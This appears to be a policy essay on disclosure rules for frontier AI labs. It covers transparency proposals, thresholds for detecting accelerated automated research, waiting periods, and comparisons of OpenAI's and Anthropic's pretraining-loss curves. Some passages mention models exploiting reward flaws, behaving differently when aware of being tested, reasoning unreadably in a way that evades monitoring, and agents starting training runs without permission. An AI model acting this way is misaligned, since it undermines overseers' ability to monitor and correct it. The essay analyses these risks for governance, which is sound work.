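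Labs would run all their training and experiments in special data centres that both governments monitored. Anyone could ask for code, experimental results or the written reasoning of the AI systems that did the research. Anything that left the data centres would also go into a public database. The public could buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on the newest models. The weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings would stay inside.

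To stop anyone from stealing the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for a share of it. Even with the whole connection, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. But the connection could still carry hundreds of pages of text every second, so a new training method would become public almost at once.

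According to the AI Futures Project, better algorithms are a lab's main advantage over its competitors, so labs would have little reason to race for them if everyone could see them immediately. For example, models that reason in numbers people can't read (sometimes called "neuralese") instead of in words might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Each lab has a reason to investigate them in case a rival does. With total transparency, a lab would see if a rival had started, and it could expect to lose any advantage of its own as soon as others read about it.

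Sharing every method would also make each lab's research more productive. If five labs each make ten different discoveries a year and share them all, each lab benefits from 50 discoveries instead of ten. All five would have to cut their research by four-fifths to return to their old pace. The effect would be smaller in practice, since labs often make the same discoveries, but it could easily outweigh any slowdown from the weaker incentive to race.

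The plan therefore does not rely on transparency alone. The two governments would limit the pace of algorithmic progress directly, with the weaker incentive to race as a second safeguard. The AI Futures Project recommends transparency mainly so that outside experts can check the labs' safety arguments, and also to make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. If a country adopted transparency without the limits, the race might well speed up.

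The group also considered keeping more of the research secret. Researchers and auditors could work inside a guarded site and publish redacted reports, or they could stay inside and release only finished models. The group very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% from the guarded site and 14% from the sealed one. The guarded site would still leak much of the progress because researchers could carry ideas out in their heads. The group accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

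Companies and governments would give up a great deal. In a Planned Obsolescence essay, a METR staff member welcomes the plan but acknowledges that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The staff member expects something more limited, based on outside auditors.

### Helping a rival that is about to win

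OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a commitment that goes beyond disclosure. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". As a typical trigger, it suggested that the other project would be more likely than not to succeed within two years.

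If two labs joined forces in this way, the combined lab would have less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for that reason, and in their model a team with no rivals takes full precautions as long as µ is at least e. The promise could also make it safer for a lab to give warnings, since it would have less to fear from a rival that had committed to helping it.

But OpenAI can't keep its promise to stop competing unless it knows how close its rivals are to success, and rivals have little reason to tell it if they doubt it would keep that promise. The Charter also lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and work out the details case by case. A lab that didn't want to stop could always decide that its rival failed one of these tests.

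### Labs abroad that disclose nothing

Information shared among American labs may reach foreign labs that share nothing in return. Suppose each lab has a 90% chance of keeping a secret for a year. If one lab tells four others and leaks are independent, the chance that the secret stays among them falls from 90% to 59%. A leaked method would help a foreign lab catch up more than any other leaked information.

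American labs that slowed down in response to one another's figures could also lose ground to Chinese labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario behind Plan A, in which analysts warn the US government that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous strategic advantage. The president therefore proposes joint regulation to China.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that a deal with China is probably necessary. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

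Even a shorter lead could provide some time, and competition among American labs is itself dangerous. If these labs exchanged reliable figures, they could at least stop racing one another out of misplaced fear. But the figures would not show whether a Chinese lab was racing in secret, so a lab mainly worried about China would have no new reason to slow down.

Internal model transparency could be extended to China, its author suggests. Chinese labs would have reason to accept, because a lab that is behind gains most from using the leader's models. To check compliance, the United States would only have to confirm that American labs could use whatever models were widely available inside Chinese labs. It would not need to inspect data centres or monitor researchers. This is a narrower task than checking how a country uses all its chips, but someone would still have to make sure that no lab was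 withholding a better model.

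## What should trigger a duty to disclose?

Any duty to disclose, whether to a rival, a government body or an auditor, needs a rule for when it applies. The largest labs have already set thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, which are their voluntary policies for handling catastrophic risks. None obliges a lab to warn its competitors, but the thresholds are the most detailed attempts so far to define a dangerous speed-up in AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met its own threshold.

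### The labs' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that the company can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

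Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years of progress in one. Suppose a lab triples its training compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. A normal year's progress is then equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the pace, a year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for automated AI research. A model reaches High if its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets two levels. The lab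 reaches the first when AI has helped make progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration that counts | Double | Fivefold, for several months | "Substantial", with no number |
| Baseline | Expected pace and fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Past rates of progress |
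| What the lab must do | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports | At High, add safeguards before deployment; at Critical, add them during development too | Tighten security and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Whom it must tell | The public, in redacted reports; an outside reviewer if the redactions are significant | Nobody, beyond what the law requires | Nobody, though it aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not contained |

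*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's speed test would come too late, since a lab that spent six months at five times its old pace would make two and a half years of progress. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined "several months" or a generational improvement, and that OpenAI does its own checking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every risk category except self-improvement.

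The same essay proposes that labs halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. In May, METR considered its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times that limit. METR has since added longer tasks, but a trigger is useful only if the measurement is still reliable at the trigger level.

OpenAI also has a separate policy for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats self-improvement as one way of losing control of a model. It ranks models by how their work compares with that of human experts and how well they can evade monitoring, not by how much they speed up research. A lab whose models only match its experts could therefore triple its pace of research without any model reaching the top tier.

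When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, it told the public the next day. This shows that a lab can disclose quickly, before it is sure that it has crossed a threshold. A similar rule for research speed would oblige a lab to disclose once it could no longer show that it was below the threshold.

### How Anthropic's threshold moved

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

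The February rewrite described the remaining threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold since the previous report.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple. Epoch AI's index rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If Anthropic counts the faster period as progress without significant AI help, a threshold of double the fastest pace is 3.8 times the pace before April 2024. If the baseline were the earlier pace, the threshold would be twice that pace, a little over half as high.

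Crossing the line also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. The first version of the policy required Anthropic to put specific safeguards in place at each level of capability. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That is a reasonable defence of a voluntary policy, but it is also a reason not to let labs write the trigger for a legal duty, because they could revise the trigger as they approached it.

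### How Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic warned in an amendment to its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the share sale documents again to report that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

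Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A competitor that followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news. Anthropic also did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Anthropic warned in the filing on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Even a lab with full access to its own data can notice a speed-up late, and a regulator or rival that relies on the lab's reports will find out later than the lab does.

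People who applied the same definition also reached different conclusions. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra read METR's report in early November and thought Anthropic had already crossed the line.

Much of this disagreement is unavoidable when the true figure is close to the threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A duty that applied once the best estimate reached 2 would have narrowly excluded Anthropic. A duty that applied as soon as the lab could not rule out a doubling would have clearly covered it, and one that applied only once the whole interval lay above 2 would have clearly excluded it. A law would have to specify which rule to use, because the choice matters more than small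 changes to the threshold.

Anthropic's definition also requires judging what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, as Lorica notes, but could only roughly estimate AI's contribution. A lab that had to disclose only AI-driven acceleration could argue for months about how much new staff or better ideas contributed. It would be simpler to trigger the duty by speed alone and have the lab explain the cause in its report. Some reports would describe speed-ups caused by extra chips, which are also worth knowing about.

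### How late a warning comes

Even under a clear rule, a speed-up takes time to detect. Suppose a lab's capability index normally rises by 15 points a year. Individual readings vary, so a reading counts as evidence of a speed-up only if it is at least 6 points above the old trend. If the lab's pace suddenly doubles to 30 points a year, its index gains 15 points a year on the old trend, so it takes 6/15 of a year, or about 5 months, to get 6 points ahead. In that time the lab makes progress that would have taken nearly 10 months at its old pace.

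Smaller speed-ups take longer to detect. At 1.25 times the old pace, the lab gains only 3.75 points a year on its old trend, so it takes about 19 months to reach the threshold. At three times the old pace, it takes less than two and a half months. In each case, the lab is by then 6 points ahead of its old trend, which is nearly five months of progress at the old pace.

A gradual speed-up is harder to catch in time. If the lab's pace rises steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, the index takes almost eleven months to get 6 points ahead. By then the lab is moving at about 1.9 times its old pace, so the alarm would give almost no warning of the doubling.

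Training and reporting schedules add further delay. A lab can score only the models it has trained, so if it finishes one every three months, a gap that reaches 6 points in the fifth month will not be detected until the sixth. If the lab has to report only every three months, disclosure could take another three months. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That is faster than a quarterly report, but the 30 days start only once Anthropic has made that determination.

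### False alarms and late ones

Lowering the bar from 6 points to 3 would halve the delay but cause many more false alarms. The figures below assume that a lab takes one reading a month and that readings vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, with errors independent from month to month. The last two columns give the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nobody's pace has changed.

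| Points above trend needed | Time to detect a doubling | Progress by then, at the old pace | False alarm at one lab | False alarm at any of five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 87% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 4.8 months | 9.6 months | 24% | 75% |
| 9 | 7.2 months | 14.4 months | 1.6% | 8% |

If five labs used a 6-point bar, at least one would probably raise a false alarm every year. A 9-point bar would make false alarms rare, but a lab could make more than a year's worth of progress before anyone heard about it.

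Requiring two consecutive monthly readings 4.5 points above trend, instead of one reading 6 points above it, would improve this trade-off. The rule would detect a doubling after about 4.6 months, slightly sooner than the single reading would, and reduce the chance of a false alarm in any given month from 2.3% to about 0.4%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the same model often holds the top score for several months and its error carries over from one reading to the next.

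It makes sense to set a low bar for starting an investigation and a much higher one for warning competitors, because the number of false alarms we can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. A false alarm takes up some staff time if the lab only has to let an auditor look at its data, but if the lab has to warn its competitors, they could speed up in response to an advance that never happened. A late warning is also less harmful if the lab has already strengthened its security and oversight.

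### A fixed level or a rate of change?

A fixed level is easier to write into law. Legislators could require a report once agents lead half of a lab's research tasks, or once a model can do research "unprompted", as in the AI Incident Reporting Act. OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lab can check whether it has reached a fixed level without estimating how fast it used to progress, and before its overall pace changes.

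But every lab that keeps improving will eventually reach a given level, even if it never speeds up. Competitors also learn more about a lab's position from a warning based on a level than from news of its pace, which matters in a close race.

A rate measures acceleration directly, but legislators have to choose a baseline and keep it. If they set the threshold at double the previous year's pace, a lab could speed up by a factor of 1.9 every year without ever reaching it. After three years, the lab would be moving almost seven times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline avoids this, but once a lab has doubled its pace, a single threshold at double gives no further warning, however much faster the lab goes.

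Competitors could get an earlier warning if a lab's expectations could trigger the duty to disclose. Anthropic's rule allows for expectations, and its November decision might have come later if it didn't. But a lab that makes no forecasts would have nothing to report, and a pessimistic lab would report earlier than an optimistic one with the same data. A law could partly solve this by requiring labs to make forecasts on a schedule and keep them, so that an auditor could later compare them with what happened.

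### Triggers proposed from outside the labs

Some researchers would tie disclosure to danger instead of speed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer et al., 2025) recommends that labs rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks created or increased by capabilities developed through automated research. It also recommends that labs be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission. Such a run would be a clear event to report. But a lab that doubled its pace of research without noticing any new danger would have nothing to disclose, even though outsiders would have less time to prepare for the next danger.

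The Institute for Progress favours an "if-then" rule. Fist and colleagues propose that policymakers specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power from that activity to safer work, such as making existing AI more widely available, building new applications, or reducing the risks of automated research and making society safer.

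Under this rule, labs might still progress much faster than today. Fist and colleagues want to prevent daily jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity, and they think there is plenty of room for progress short of that. They leave the thresholds to later analysis and propose that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid improvement.

An activity can trigger disclosure sooner than an index can. If the threshold were letting agents launch large training runs without human approval, a lab would know it had crossed the threshold on the day it changed its rules. It could still evade the duty by having a person approve every run without reading the request. The scheme also needs a reporting duty, because it depends on someone outside the lab learning that the lab has exceeded a threshold.

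### What forecasters would take as a warning

A good trigger should change what well-informed people expect. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, examined which results would do so. It asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events in general) how likely AI progress was to triple in pace, and how their answers would change if AI passed various tests by 2027.

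METR defined a tripling in the pace of AI progress using effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a lab uses twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as having tripled if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

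The experts' median estimate of the chance of a tripling was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, while the experts would raise theirs only to 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change the estimates little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The month-long test would therefore be a more informative trigger, although neither group would expect a tripling even if AI passed it.

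The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

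The percentages are rough because the survey had only 18 participants, some of whom seemed to interpret the questions differently. It also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic by more than a year. But the disagreement about harm makes it hard to base a threshold on when acceleration becomes dangerous. Many of the superforecasters did not think tenfold acceleration was especially dangerous, while many of the experts were already worried without any acceleration. Legislators would find it easier to agree on when outsiders need more information.

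### A speed limit on self-improvement

A waiting period would avoid having to measure acceleration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the passage Lifland quotes, he suggests that after training a significantly more capable model, a lab should have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

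Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to other projects, including alignment.

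These measures would probably cause only short delays. The AI Futures Project estimated how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

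The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, so it doesn't independently support that group's estimates. But its explanation for such short delays is convincing. During the wait, researchers keep using the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a lab that holds it back for 60 days loses only about six days of work.

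Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes that AI might reach the most dangerous levels after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

A waiting period has an advantage as a trigger for disclosure, though, regardless of how much it slows progress. A lab knows the day it finishes training a model. If it had to notify someone that day, the recipient would have 14, 60 or 90 days to respond before the model began to speed up research. With the index in the earlier example, the recipient would not be notified until about five months after the speed-up began.

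Someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. If a wait applied only to improvements of at least 5 index points, a lab could make ten improvements of 4 points each and gain 40 points without waiting. A law could prevent this by adding up all improvements since the last model that completed a wait. A rival that received a notice would also learn that a new model existed, and so roughly when to expect its release. That is a good reason to send the notice to a government body first.

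### One trigger or several

Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. A disclosure duty would also benefit from several thresholds. Using the same index, a lab could be required to call in an auditor at 3 points above trend, report to the government at 6 and warn its rivals at 9. If its pace doubled, it would have to call in the auditor after about two and a half months and warn its rivals almost five months later. False alarms would be frequent at 3 points but would do little harm, because most would go no further than the auditor.

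Smaller steps also give labs less reason to cheat. If a single threshold triggered every duty at once, a lab at 5.9 points would have a strong incentive to delay a test or switch benchmarks. It would gain less by doing so if the next step added only an audit. But smaller steps would also give labs and regulators more boundaries to argue over, and a rival that learned which step a lab had reached would know that lab's pace more precisely.

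A lab would not learn from any trigger of this kind that its rivals were moving slowly, which may be what it most needs to know. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would resume only if it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in this situation.

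If labs had to report only when they crossed a threshold, Anthropic would mostly learn that a rival was close behind, which would release it from this promise. It could treat silence as evidence that its rivals were slower only if it trusted them to notice a speed-up promptly and report it. Reports on a fixed schedule, even from labs whose pace had not changed, would give Anthropic the evidence it needs to hold back.

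## How could rivals trust one another's figures?

Regular reports would help Anthropic hold back only if it could believe its rivals' figures. Labs came closest to reporting their capabilities to one another in November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published how well their models, including unreleased ones, predict text. Neither could check the other's figures, and they disagreed about whether labs should base shared limits on this measure.

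### OpenAI publishes its curve

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. To test the model, the lab gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

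Suppose a test has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. The perplexity is about 2.2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The essay, published on 22 November, included OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

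overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scores. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between the first and last of these, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

Most of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss was recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November, so at the recent rate it would reach that range about two and a half months later.

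Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which labs would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), this would require better monitoring tools, such as a successor to those that read a model's chain of thought. Labs would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims.

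On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked other labs to agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That criticism is fair if each lab judges its own proof, but otherwise too harsh, because labs would have to prove something before a limit moved.

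### Anthropic replies in kind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's essay valuable and was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports the losses of Anthropic's models. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there for two more versions. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

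Competitors could learn from this that, by August, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it had not yet released. They could also learn that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, well ahead of Fable 5.2 at 179.4. They could not have learned either fact by testing Anthropic's products.

OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity scores prompted Anthropic to publish its own 12 days later. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained such scores. If he was right, Anthropic published in December scores it had treated as secret in November. Google, which Mowshowitz also urged to publish, had not done so by early December.

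### Why the two curves can't be compared

A competitor can conclude almost nothing from the fact that Anthropic's 0.225 looks far better than OpenAI's 0.732. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each lab tests its models on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could score very differently at the two companies.

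Even on identical text, scores depend on how a lab splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 75. If one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.94. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but a rival would still need both models' results on the same file.

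A single lab's curve can have similar problems. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how its models divide text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement partly produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the recent acceleration, and he thinks one lab's scores over time are useful even if nobody can compare them with another lab's. A competitor can see that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but not whether OpenAI is ahead.

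### What pretraining loss misses

After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write code and follow instructions. The pretraining loss is fixed before this stage begins, so it doesn't reflect the resulting gains in capability. Kaplan combines OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the capability index to show how large those gains can be.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
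|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, the scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built around pretraining would weaken as labs found other ways to improve their models.

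Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on loss might miss. He tested the base models (the versions before later training) behind 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points for each year between releases, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If closed labs are similar, progress under a cap on loss would continue at about 52% of the current pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether they are, especially since labs under a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

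Loss, like other measures of outcomes, doesn't show how much of an improvement came from AI, which limits its use to a lab trying to judge how far its rivals have automated their research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give the share of model development done by AI at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### How a lab could game a limit

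Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, so a lab under a perplexity limit would want its models to look worse at predicting text than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be highly capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

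A subtler trick could work almost as well. Suppose a lab makes its model spread a tenth of its probability over nonsense tokens. The probability of every correct token then falls by a tenth, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.81, and so would meet a rule that loss must not fall below 0.75. The lab could remove the nonsense afterwards with a little further training.

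Kaplan describes less blatant methods, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or using an objective other than predicting the next token. A lab might adopt any of these for honest reasons, so an auditor could find it hard to say what counts as cheating. They would also do little harm to the lab's business, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. A lab that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, which is a good argument for using the index as well. However, a lab could also lower its score by testing its models with less effort than it puts into using them.

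A lab could also obey a limit while preparing to go well past it. Larsen and colleagues point out that it would keep discovering better training methods in the meantime. If research went on at the 2026 rate for six months, a lab held at 0.70 would have enough unused improvements to reach about 0.62 in its next run. A rival that saw only the 0.70 score would think the lab had made no progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay would provide extra time and labs could amend the rules as they found loopholes.

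Kaplan's third objection is that capping pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A model may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward for a training task, and Anthropic runs thousands of these tasks. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). But Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is why OpenAI wants to limit them.

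### What an accurate report can leave out

A competitor could draw the wrong conclusion from the two labs' posts even if every number in them is correct. On Anthropic's index, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configurations, so a competitor can't tell from the three-point difference which lab is ahead.

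Labs can change their tests and definitions between reports. OpenAI has tracked its loss since at least 2019, but the published scores come from what it calls its "current main evaluation dataset". A lab that switched to a harder dataset could hide a year's improvement unless it retested its older models. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times, so a report of being "below the threshold" could have meant something different each time.

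Unreleased models are the easiest to omit, because outsiders have no list to check against. OpenAI included one and Anthropic three, but neither disclosure proves there were no others. A lab could leave out a stronger model, the kind that matters most for measuring automated research, on the grounds that it was still training, was only an experiment or wasn't planned for release.

Claims of restraint are no easier to verify. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals could not check whether that was true. OpenAI's August figures showed that a lab can restrict work on its best model and use most of the chips for others.

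### A common test run by an outsider

Some of these problems would disappear if an outsider tested the models instead of the labs themselves. The outsider could assemble text that no lab had seen, run every lab's models on it and correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a test set fairly easily. Ivanov has already done something similar for open models, using text written after all of them had finished training. He got nearly the same result with code, web pages and miscellaneous text, so the labs would probably not have to argue for long about which to use.

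Ivanov could download the models he tested, but an outsider would need a closed lab's permission to access its base models. The lab could train on any text the outsider sent it, so the outsider would have to run the test on the lab's own machines or use each text only once.

The test would also need to be large. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average over 10,000 independent tokens would then have a standard error of 0.015, which is larger than the 0.012 difference between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model. With a million, the standard error would fall to 0.0015.

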